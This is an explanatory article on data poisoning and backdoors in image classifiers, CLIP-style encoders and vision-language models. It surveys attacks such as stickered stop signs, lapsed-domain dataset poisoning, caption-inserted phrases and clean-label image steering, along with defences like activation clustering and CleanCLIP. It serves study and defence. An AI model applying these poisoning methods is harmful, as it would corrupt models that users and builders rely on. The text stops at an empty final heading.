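# Data poisoning in multimodal models and newer AI architectures

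## How data poisoning works and how multimodal models are built

In data poisoning, an attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort images or texts into a fixed list of categories. Many current AI systems instead take in photographs, speech and video along with text, and respond with sentences, pictures or robot movements. Their builders often assemble them from parts that other organisations trained. It is still unclear how much of the classifier research applies to these systems. The classifier case is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

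### A classifier that misreads stop signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. A clean training example is a photograph with the correct label. To make a poisoned example, they copied a stop-sign photograph, added a small sticker to the sign and changed the label to "speed limit". They then trained the network on clean and poisoned examples together.

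Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. Nearly all the labels are right, so the network learns to read road signs. It can match the poisoned labels only by letting the sticker override the rest of the sign, so it learns to do that too. This is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is in the input. Gu and colleagues observed the backdoor inside the network, where three groups of neurons in a late layer fired only when the sticker was present.

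Two measurements describe such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's intended output:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that give the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}$$

When measuring how often a backdoor works, a careful tester leaves out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, since a correct answer would count as a success. A network trained without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean images correctly. Three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. A customer who tested them only on ordinary photographs would probably have accepted all three.

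The averages hide a drop in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3% in the worst case, so checking each class separately might have raised suspicion. Stickers also cause some errors without a backdoor. In a variant of the attack meant to cause any wrong answer, they cut the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's to 1.3%, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without running the same test on an honest model.

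The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. The stickered stop signs are dirty-label poison because a person can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poison consists of examples that look correct to a person.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks an input or a concept in advance, such as a particular photograph, and poisons the training set so that the model gets it wrong. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this on a model that learns to match images with captions and can therefore serve as a classifier. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of a dataset of about 400 million, a poison rate of 0.00025%, and the model then gave the chosen image the wrong label in 60% of attempts. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input at test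 time, so a search for triggers would find nothing.

### What the attacker controls

The word "poisoning" covers attackers with very different powers. An attacker with data-only access can add or alter training examples but has no control over the model or the training procedure. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, describes an attacker of this kind, a malicious contributor who can modify some of the contributed images and, if the attack requires it, their labels. An attacker with training access controls the training procedure or the weights. In a component release, the attacker publishes a compromised part that other people build into their own systems, and has full control of the part until it is released but no control over how it is used afterwards.

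*BadNets* assumes an attacker with training access, even though its method is to poison data. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. In some of their experiments with handwritten digits, they had to change the training settings before the network would fit the poisoned examples, which someone who only contributes data cannot do. They also tested something close to a component release, in which a user downloads a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network's accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger sticker was 61.6%, against 70.2% for one retrained from a clean network, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. It recovered much of its strength when they edited the weights of the sticker-detecting neurons before release, but this reduced accuracy on clean signs.

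An attacker's access also limits how much of the training data they can plausibly poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work kept to poison rates of 5% or lower, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the model's builder. A builder who is also the attacker can poison the entire training set. A defence that works at a 1% poison rate may therefore not work on a model from a dishonest supplier.

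*Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closest to counting these assumptions for multimodal models. Of the 16 papers it covers, only four (25%) justify their assumptions about the attacker, and at most three (fewer than 20%) test anything outside their main setting. The preprint groups attacks by stage, and the stages match the access levels only loosely. Some papers assume the attacker has full access to the data for pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Others limit the attacker to instruction tuning, a later round that uses example requests with good answers. One group of attacks changes only the inputs at test time and needs no access to training, so it is not poisoning in the sense used here.

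"Training-time" in that scheme can mean data-only access or full training access. The preprint uses this category for both an attack through poisoned image–text pairs and an attack on prompt learning, a method that tunes a model's prompts instead of its weights. It has no separate category for component release, although one defence in the sample is designed to inspect pretrained encoders before deployment. The sample of sixteen papers is also small and mixed, and at least two of them study text-only language models. The preprint does show that a reader has to check the access level for each attack.

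### How outside data gets into training

For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could get data-only access. Carlini and colleagues examined how the attacker would get it. Large image-caption datasets such as LAION-400M usually store captions and web addresses rather than images, and each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain name lapses, whoever buys it controls what its addresses return. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. The attacker can't change the captions, so the attack has to use captions that already suit it. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains, served no images from them, and in six months recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

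They described a related weakness in Wikipedia. Training sets use periodic snapshots of it, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even after moderators revert it. They estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though bans and rate limits would lower that figure. They also looked for signs that anyone had exploited lapsed domains in two of the datasets and found none.

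That work is now partly out of date. Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to an image, and the most popular download tool can check them. But the check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures.

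Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would end up in a language model's training text. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction and 5.5% of those survived the filters, so the end-to-end probability is

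$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia contributes to one modern training corpus (0.067%). The 0.13% figure somewhat overstates an attacker's reach because it assumes a comment on every page that has a comment section. Text in advertisements almost never reached the corpus. The researchers' pipeline discards everything except text, so the estimate does not apply to images or sound.

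Later stages use smaller and better-guarded data. Instruction data pairs requests with good answers, and preference data records which of several answers people like better. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) criticize many papers for assuming that an attacker can reach this material, when developers produce it under supervision and clean it carefully. They add that later training can weaken the effect of earlier poison. Graf and colleagues observed this in their experiments. After instruction tuning on clean data, their smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an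 attacker could be among them.

Fine-tuning services let an attacker poison a model more directly. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. A malicious customer has data-only access but writes the whole training set, which He and colleagues list separately as full access to data with no access to the model. If the provider is malicious instead, the attacker has training access, as in *BadNets*.

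Some attacks don't change the model's weights. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it is in use, such as an e-mail or a web page. An attacker can also tamper with an agent's saved memory or with a retrieval store, the collection of documents a system searches before it answers. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish these attacks from poisoning by which flow of information the attacker corrupts, and reserve "poisoning" for attacks on learning. He and colleagues, however, count a tampered retrieval store as data poisoning too. An operator can remove a retrieval attack by deleting the bad document, but a poisoned model keeps its behaviour after the poisoned data is deleted. The same web comment could be an injection when a browsing agent reads it today and poison if a crawler collects it for next year's model.

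### From an image or a sound to an answer

Models that combine several kinds of input generally work in three steps: they encode each input, fuse the results, and generate the output (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*). A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in free text, usually has a separate network for each step.

The encoder receives the image as a grid of small patches and turns it into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch. Many encoders come from contrastive training on captioned images, which yields a shared representation space, where a picture and a sentence with similar meaning lie close together. The connector, a small network also known as a projector, then maps these vectors into the input space of a language model, where each word or word fragment (a token) already has a vector of its own.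 From there on the language model treats the image as if it were a stretch of text. With an image x, a question q, an encoder E and a connector C, it produces its answer y one token at a time according to

$$p(y_t \mid C(E(x)),\, q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Models process sound in much the same way. Software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries at each moment, and a speech encoder turns the chart into vectors. Each second of speech produces many vectors, so the connector often merges neighbouring ones to shorten the sequence. Some models instead use cross-attention, extra layers inside the language model that retrieve information from the image vectors.

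Builders rarely train all of this from scratch. They usually take an existing encoder and an existing language model, train the connector on captioned images, and then train the connector and the language model on instruction data, often with the encoder's weights frozen. A poisoned example can change only the weights that are updated at that stage, but a compromised encoder already contains its backdoor before the builder starts training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which the encoder maps images containing the trigger to the representation of something else. The language model then describes the wrong picture, even though its own weights contain no backdoor.

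A unified autoregressive model has no connector. A tokenizer turns each image into a sequence of codes from a fixed codebook, and a single network learns to predict the next token, text or image, in a combined sequence. A decoder turns image tokens back into pixels. Text and images therefore share most of the weights, and an attack can target either kind of output. The tokenizer is often still trained separately, so an attack through a released component remains possible.

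Research has covered these designs unevenly. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. Only 11 of the 65 concern attacks on training.

### Latent separability

The sticker-detecting neurons in the road-sign classifier could help identify the poisoned examples. Most training examples labelled "speed limit" are real speed-limit signs, but a few are stop signs with stickers. The network uses different features to give both the same label, so its internal activations should differ between them. The assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in a model's internal representations is called latent separability.

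Activation clustering applies the assumption directly. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records a late layer's activations for every example in a class, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. The split occurs even when the class contains no poisoned examples, so the defender also has to check whether one group is unusually small or unusually far from the other.

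Spectral methods look for a direction in place of groups. Let h_i be the activation vector of example i, μ the average over its class, and v the direction in which the vectors of that class vary most. Each example gets the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender discards the highest scorers and retrains. The reasoning is that a poisoned group pulls the class apart. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the class and their average lies a distance d from the clean average, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two. When that term is large, v points along this line and the poison scores high. When ε is small, the signal fades quickly. At 1% of the class, d must be about ten times the clean examples' own spread in that direction for the variance merely to double.

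Attackers know about these tests. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack, lists clustering and outlier detection in feature space among the checks an attacker should expect a victim to run. Poisoned and clean examples also aren't guaranteed to separate in feature space, and in some speech models they don't.

### What classifiers have and the newer systems lack

Both methods begin by sorting the training set by label, which works because a classifier has a fixed set of labels. A model that writes free text has no classes to sort by, and thousands of different sentences may express the attacker's intended output. Measuring the attack success rate therefore also requires judgement. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* found that papers use "attack success rate" for shifts in retrieval accuracy, for compliance with a request, and for triggers judged only qualitatively.

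A classifier also has one input type, so its defender knows which input to check. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Safety Landscape for Foundation Models*, point out that many single-modality defences assume the defender knows which input the attacker has compromised. In a system that reads images and text together, the trigger may be in either one, or split between the two so that each half is harmless alone.

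A classifier is usually one network trained as a whole. The defender in *SCR* has the full training set and controls training, both of which are needed to train on suspect data, read the activations and train again. Someone who downloads an encoder normally doesn't have its training data and had no control over how it was trained. Even a defender with both must choose whether to read the activations in the encoder, the connector or the language model, and a backdoor that stands out in one may be hard to see in another.

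## Poisoning models trained to match images with captions

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that share a representation space. It has no fixed list of classes. A poisoned example is just a picture with a caption, and nobody reads the captions before training.

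### The contrastive loss

Training works through the data in batches of N image–caption pairs and adjusts both encoders to reduce a quantity known as the contrastive loss. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right)$$

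Here I_j is the image encoder's vector for the j-th image and T_k is the text encoder's vector for the k-th caption, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which for these vectors equals cosine similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is positive and learned along with the model's weights, and a smaller τ exaggerates differences in similarity. Each fraction in the first sum is the share of an image's total score, across all captions in the batch, that goes to its own caption. The second sum does the same for each caption across the images. The loss is low when every share is close to 1.

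Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1. The first two pairs are genuine, but an attacker supplied the third, which joins a second photograph of a dog to a caption about a banana. The similarities below are invented.

| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a bus at a stop" | "a ripe banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus photo | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's dog photo | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

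For the attacker's photo, the dog caption scores e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the other two score e¹ ≈ 2.7 each. The banana caption's share is therefore

$$\frac{2.7}{54.6+2.7+2.7}\approx 0.045$$

and the photo adds −log 0.045 ≈ 3.10 to the first sum, before the division by 2N. The genuine dog photo gives its own caption a share of 0.965 and adds only 0.04.

The gap between a share and 1 also determines how strongly training pulls a photo and its caption together. In units of 1/τ, the first sum pulls the attacker's photo towards the banana caption with a strength of 1 − 0.045 = 0.955 and pushes it away from the dog caption with a strength of 0.909. It pulls the genuine dog photo towards its own caption with a strength of only 0.035, about 27 times weaker than the pull between the false pair. The second sum works in the same direction. If later updates change the attacker's photo's similarity to 0.2 with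 the dog caption and 0.4 with the banana caption, its contribution to the first sum falls from 3.10 to 0.17. Outside this small example, many genuine dog pairs pull the other way.

Training could reduce the loss just as well by moving the banana caption's vector towards the photo's instead. To make this less likely and corrupt the image encoder, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired the same image with several different captions for the same wrong label. Moving one image vector is then simpler than moving many caption vectors.

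### How few examples were enough

Carlini and Terzis were the first to test poisoning on models trained to match images with captions. Their attacker can tamper only with the training data and can't influence how anyone uses the model afterwards. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two sets of image-caption pairs from the web, one with 3 million pairs and one with 15 million.

For targeted poisoning, they chose an image and a wrong label at random and counted how many of 32 trained models gave the image that label. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million succeeded 40% of the time. In the larger dataset, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoors needed more poisoned pairs. With 300 among the 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant loss of clean accuracy. Earlier clean-label backdoors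 in ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% of the training data on average.

The backdoor strongly affected the representation space. Two unrelated photographs normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78. Bansal and colleagues later compared photographs with triggered copies of themselves. The average similarity was 0.8 in a clean model but only 0.19 in a backdoored one, so the trigger outweighed most of what was in the picture. The triggered images formed their own cluster, as latent separability predicts.

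Bansal and colleagues later reported higher attack success rates on the same 3-million-pair dataset, reaching 95.3% with 75 poisoned pairs and 98.1% with 300. They trained for 64 passes over the data, compared with 30 for Carlini and Terzis, and used much smaller batches. Either difference might explain the gap, but neither paper isolates the cause. Bansal and colleagues also showed that the attack can work with accurate captions. When they added a trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned the target class, 1,500 examples gave an attack success rate of 83.6%. Checking whether each caption fits its image would not reveal this kind of poisoning, which is clean-label in the sense that the captions are correct.

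Trained on 3 million pairs, these models classified only about 19% of ImageNet test images correctly, while the comparable CLIP model that OpenAI released classifies 59.6% correctly. That weakness probably did not make them easier to attack, though. Carlini and Terzis found that a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it sometimes, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues later carried out the targeted attack on a dataset of about 400 million pairs.

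### The image side and the text side

Carlini and Terzis concentrated on the image encoder. Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, compared it with the text encoder in an image-search task, where a user types a description and the system returns the images whose vectors are closest to the description's vector. Their attack is targeted poisoning with data-only access. They fine-tuned the released CLIP model on data in which 125 pairs (0.08%) matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. In a second dataset, they linked boats to dogs at a poison rate of 0.24%.

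They then repeated the attack with one encoder frozen, so that only the other could learn the false link. The table gives the average rank of the first wrong-class image in the search results, and how often such an image ranked first.

| Encoders trained | Rank, sheep → aeroplane | Came first | Rank, boat → dog | Came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.2 | 28.0% | 15.3 | 1.2% |
| Image only | 3.0 | 20.0% | 17.6 | 0.8% |
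| Text only | 3.5 | 25.6% | 23.2 | 3.2% |
| Neither | 47.9 | 0.0% | 126.7 | 0.4% |

Either encoder can learn the false link without the other, so freezing one of them is not a defence. Poisoning the image encoder raised the rank of the wrong pictures slightly more on average, while poisoning the text encoder more often put one in first place. Yang and colleagues also found that poisoning moved image vectors further from their clean positions than it moved text vectors. These differences are small and depend on the measure, so it is hard to say which encoder is more vulnerable. The experiments also start from a trained CLIP model and use fairly small datasets, so they provide little evidence about which encoder would learn the false link during pretraining.

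Yang and colleagues also tested a simple filter. They used a separate CLIP model to measure how well each caption fitted its picture and discarded the worst matches. The highest-ranked aeroplane then fell from about rank 2 to rank 49. This filter works on dirty-label pairs. Other filters measure how densely populated the space around an example is.

### Why the choice of concepts matters

The same attack can be much stronger for some pairs of concepts than for others. Yang and colleagues tried every combination of 20 classes and usually brought the wrong images to around rank 10, but they found it harder to link other captions to pictures of people. Many photographs labelled "chair" or "TV monitor" also show people, so the training set contained far more unpoisoned images of people than its labels indicated, and the same poison rate had less effect.

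Most attacks pick their concepts and examples at random. In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that random selection makes these attacks look weaker than they are, because the many benign examples can dilute badly chosen poison until the attack fails. Their method selects concepts that are already similar in meaning, and examples that they judge to be robust. They report that it significantly strengthened two existing attacks, AtoB and ShadowCast, without harming the models' ordinary performance.

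The loss suggests why similarity helps the attacker. In the three-pair example, suppose the false caption had been "a wolf in the snow", with a starting similarity of 0.3 to the attacker's dog photo. The photo would have added 1.35 to the first sum instead of 3.10, and its vector would not have had to move as far. Mismatches between similar concepts may also be harder to detect, because a dog photo with a wolf caption could be an honest mistake, while one with a banana caption is an obvious error. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poison, describes *MP-Nav*'s poisoned pairs as individually plausible. Confusing similar concepts can still be serious. A lay summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model that mistakes one medicine for another. An average success rate over random concept pairs therefore probably understates what a careful attacker could do.

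### Where a poisoned encoder ends up

People rarely train a CLIP model for only one purpose. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the class whose caption is most similar to it. Image search ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a text query. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also lists image segmentation, image generation and video summaries among CLIP's uses. Vision-language models usually keep only CLIP's image encoder. A corrupted image encoder can affect all of these systems, but corruption confined to the text encoder would not affect a vision-language model that discards that encoder.

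Poisoning can still work when the encoder is used on new data. Yang and colleagues taught CLIP the sheep-to-aeroplane link on one dataset and tested it on another, where the first aeroplane still appeared at an average rank of 2.0. However, Carlini and Terzis found cases in which a backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not in a classifier trained on the same encoder's vectors, and they could not explain the difference.

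Further training of the encoder itself does more to remove a backdoor. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a backdoored image encoder on 50,000 clean, labelled images, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 0.17% for all four types of backdoor they tried. Builders of vision-language models often freeze the encoder, so they miss this training, which can remove a backdoor they don't know about.

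An attacker can also start from a model that has already been trained. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. They envisioned an attacker who puts the altered model back on the web for others to download, a component release that doesn't require getting anything into OpenAI's training data.

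### Compromised prompts in medical models

An attacker can release a component much smaller than an encoder. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) studied four medical models built like CLIP. They tested MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on tissue images. Hospitals can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves both encoders frozen and tunes only a short sequence of vectors placed before each class name. In the attack, a dishonest service provider trains the prompt, or somebody uploads a compromised prompt to a public repository. The attacker optimises the prompt and the trigger together, so the attack requires training access to the prompt, followed by its release as a component. The attack does not poison the pretraining data, so the results are not evidence about what poisoning that data would do.

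Khan and colleagues took a prompt and trigger made for one model and used them unchanged on another. On BioMedCLIP, attacks made for MedCLIP were less than 10 percentage points weaker than attacks made for BioMedCLIP itself, but attacks transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP weakened considerably. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, the results depended much more on the dataset than on the direction of transfer. On one set of digestive-tract images, the attack kept nearly all its strength, even though the transferred prompt noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

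Part of the asymmetry might come from BioMedCLIP being an easy target. In tests without any transfer, prompts trained with a simple fixed patch as the trigger gave attack success rates of 94% to 100% on BioMedCLIP and only 28% to 51% on MedCLIP. If nearly any trigger works on one model, successful transfer to it is weaker evidence of what the two models share.

The triggered images here did not form a single cluster, unlike those in Bansal and colleagues' poisoned encoders. Khan and colleagues suggest that the backdoor lies partly in the prompt on the text side, so a defender who clusters only image vectors could miss it. To repair the model, they train a new prompt on a small clean dataset while pushing it away from the suspect one. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% in the best case but only from 82.0% to 66.4% in the worst.

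### Breaking the false association

Bansal and colleagues propose CleanCLIP, a defence for someone who has a poisoned encoder and some clean captioned images but not the original training data. It continues training on the clean pairs to reduce a weighted sum of the ordinary contrastive loss and a self-supervised loss. The self-supervised loss handles images and text separately. It trains the model to match each image with an altered copy of itself rather than with altered copies of the other images in the batch, and to match each caption with a reworded copy in the same way. The idea is that a backdoor depends on a link between a trigger in the picture and words in the caption, so organising images and captions each by their own content should weaken that link.

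Bansal and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together, using 100,000 clean pairs to repair models trained on data with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in the last column.

| Further training | Visible patch | Faint overlay | Slight warping | Clean-label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18–19% |
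| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 18–19% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18–19% |

More training on clean pairs alone had almost no effect. But in Yang and colleagues' attack, which linked sheep to aeroplanes, ordinary fine-tuning on clean captions cut the share of sheep queries with an aeroplane in the top ten results from 94% to 5%. This is probably because their attack has no trigger. Clean data contains many correctly captioned sheep, which contradict the false link, but it never contains a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. Yang and colleagues also introduced their poison during a short fine-tuning run, which may have made it easier to remove.

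The original experiments already showed CleanCLIP's weaknesses. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the visible patch still worked half the time. With clean pairs from a different source, it worked 29% of the time in one case, and accuracy on clean images dropped by about four points. On the poisoned version of OpenAI's CLIP, the attack still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 94.6%. The method also needs data that is free of poison. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that the same combination of losses fails to protect a model trained with it from the start on poisoned data, and Bansal and colleagues saw the same with three of their four backdoors.

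*Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports a more basic limit, which is that CleanCLIP fails when the trigger is unrelated to the alterations the method makes to images. In one experiment, a striped trigger survived the cleaning. Adding stripes to the list of alterations removed it, but a text trigger still survived. This fits how the self-supervised loss works, since matching an image with its altered copy trains the encoder to ignore that particular kind of alteration. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose alterations to suit it.

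*CleanerCLIP* (2024) modifies CleanCLIP and reduced the success rates of two standard backdoors from above 91% to below 0.5%, although both used triggers that CleanCLIP already handles fairly well. *Perturb and Recover* notes that an attack called BadCLIP also gets past CleanCLIP, but the attacker needs access to the model, not just the data, to design the trigger. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to BadCLIP that specifically aims to create backdoors that persist through continued fine-tuning.

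## Poisoning vision-language models that answer in free text

A vision-language model can inherit a backdoor from its encoder, and an attacker can also poison the example answers it is trained on. Developers usually start this training with instruction tuning and often add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

### Where the poison enters

An instruction-tuning example consists of an image x, a question q and a reference answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_N. With the encoder E and connector C from earlier, training reduces the loss

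$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid C(E(x)),\, q,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives each token of the reference answer a high probability. An attacker can alter the image, the question or the answer, and the same formula applies to the altered example as to any other.

Poisoning can affect a model even if it changes only a small part of an answer. Suppose an attacker replaces "man" with "dog" in a twelve-token caption, and the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to "dog" and 0.9 to each of the other eleven tokens. The false word then accounts for about 80% of the example's loss, so training mainly raises the probability of "dog" and has little effect on the rest of the sentence.

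A common method of preference tuning is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has an image, a question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,q)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this round. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The obvious way to poison such a pair is to swap the two answers, but an attacker can also alter only the image.

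### Slanted descriptions and inserted messages

An attacker has more options when a model answers in free text than when it is a classifier, which can only return one of its existing labels. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a trigger makes the model write "dog" instead of "person". The rest of the description stays fluent and adapts to the false word. Given a triggered photograph of three people at dinner, the model described three dogs sharing a meal. An attacker can also slant an answer without naming a wrong object. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trained models to describe junk food as healthy.

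A third aim is to insert a message into an otherwise accurate answer. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents VLOOD, an attack that adds a fixed phrase to the caption of any image with the trigger. The attacker has a trained model but not its training data, so they retrain the model with a modified loss function on 3,000 public image–text pairs from a different source and 3,000 poisoned copies of those pairs. The attack requires control over training, and the attacker would still have to get the altered model to victims, for example by offering it as a free download.

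The attacker wants control of the loss to keep the phrase out of captions for clean images. With the ordinary loss, the phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images but also in 62.7% of captions for clean ones, so users would notice it. One added term keeps the model's answers to clean images close to those of the original model, but used alone it removed the backdoor. A second term keeps the poisoned answers close to their intended wording, and a changing weight balances clean against poisoned examples. With both terms and the changing weight, the phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images and in none for clean ones.

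The same experiment gives little support for Lyu and colleagues' other claim, that their method keeps the rest of a triggered caption faithful to the picture. On CIDEr, which scores a caption by its similarity to human-written captions, captions for triggered images scored 110.7 with the full method and 111.4 with the ordinary loss. The clearer gains were on clean images, where false activations disappeared and the score rose from 111.9 to 115.0.

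### Clean-label poisoning of captions

Anyone who compares a caption with its picture can see that "person" has been swapped for "dog". *Shadowcast*, a targeted poisoning attack, avoided such visible errors by using images that look normal to a person but that the encoder represents as something else. The text matches what a person sees, but the model learns to associate it with the encoder's representation of the image.

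Later papers disagree about whether *Shadowcast* is clean-label. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) discusses it among clean-label attacks. Guo and colleagues class it as dirty-label because it needs new text for its images and can't poison an existing image–caption pair by changing only the image. It is clean-label by the definition used here, which depends on whether examples look correct to a person.

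CBV, a backdoor attack with data-only access, meets the stricter condition because the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the model that someone will train on it. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, repaints the most important part of an ordinary training photograph. At each step, the attack steers the image so that its CLIP vector moves towards that of a picture containing the trigger. The photograph still looks natural and keeps its caption, but a model trained on it learns to link the trigger's features with the words of that caption.

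Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set and tested four models on captioning and on answering questions about images. The table gives attack success rates for both tasks, and accuracy on ordinary questions with and without the poison.

| Model | Success, captions | Success, questions | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.8% | 84.9% | 78.2% | 74.9% |
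| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 84.1% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 79.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 76.9% |

Five older clean-label methods, all designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded only 5% to 15% of the time on the same models. Guo and colleagues argue that those methods copy just enough of a triggered image to change a class label, while a caption depends on much more of the picture's content. CBV also steers the image towards a text description of the triggered picture. Consistent with this explanation, its success rate on LLaVA fell from 85.8% to 74.5% when they removed that text.

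However, the attack also reduced ordinary performance. Accuracy dropped by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and LLaVA's CIDEr score fell from 131.2 to 121.1. A builder with a clean model for comparison might notice the decline. At a 2% poison rate, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and higher rates reduced ordinary performance further.

Guo and colleagues also tested *Shadowcast* and measured success rates of 56% to 66%. Those figures are hard to interpret because they counted responses to triggered images, and *Shadowcast* was designed to work without a trigger.

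### Correct preferences that teach a wrong answer

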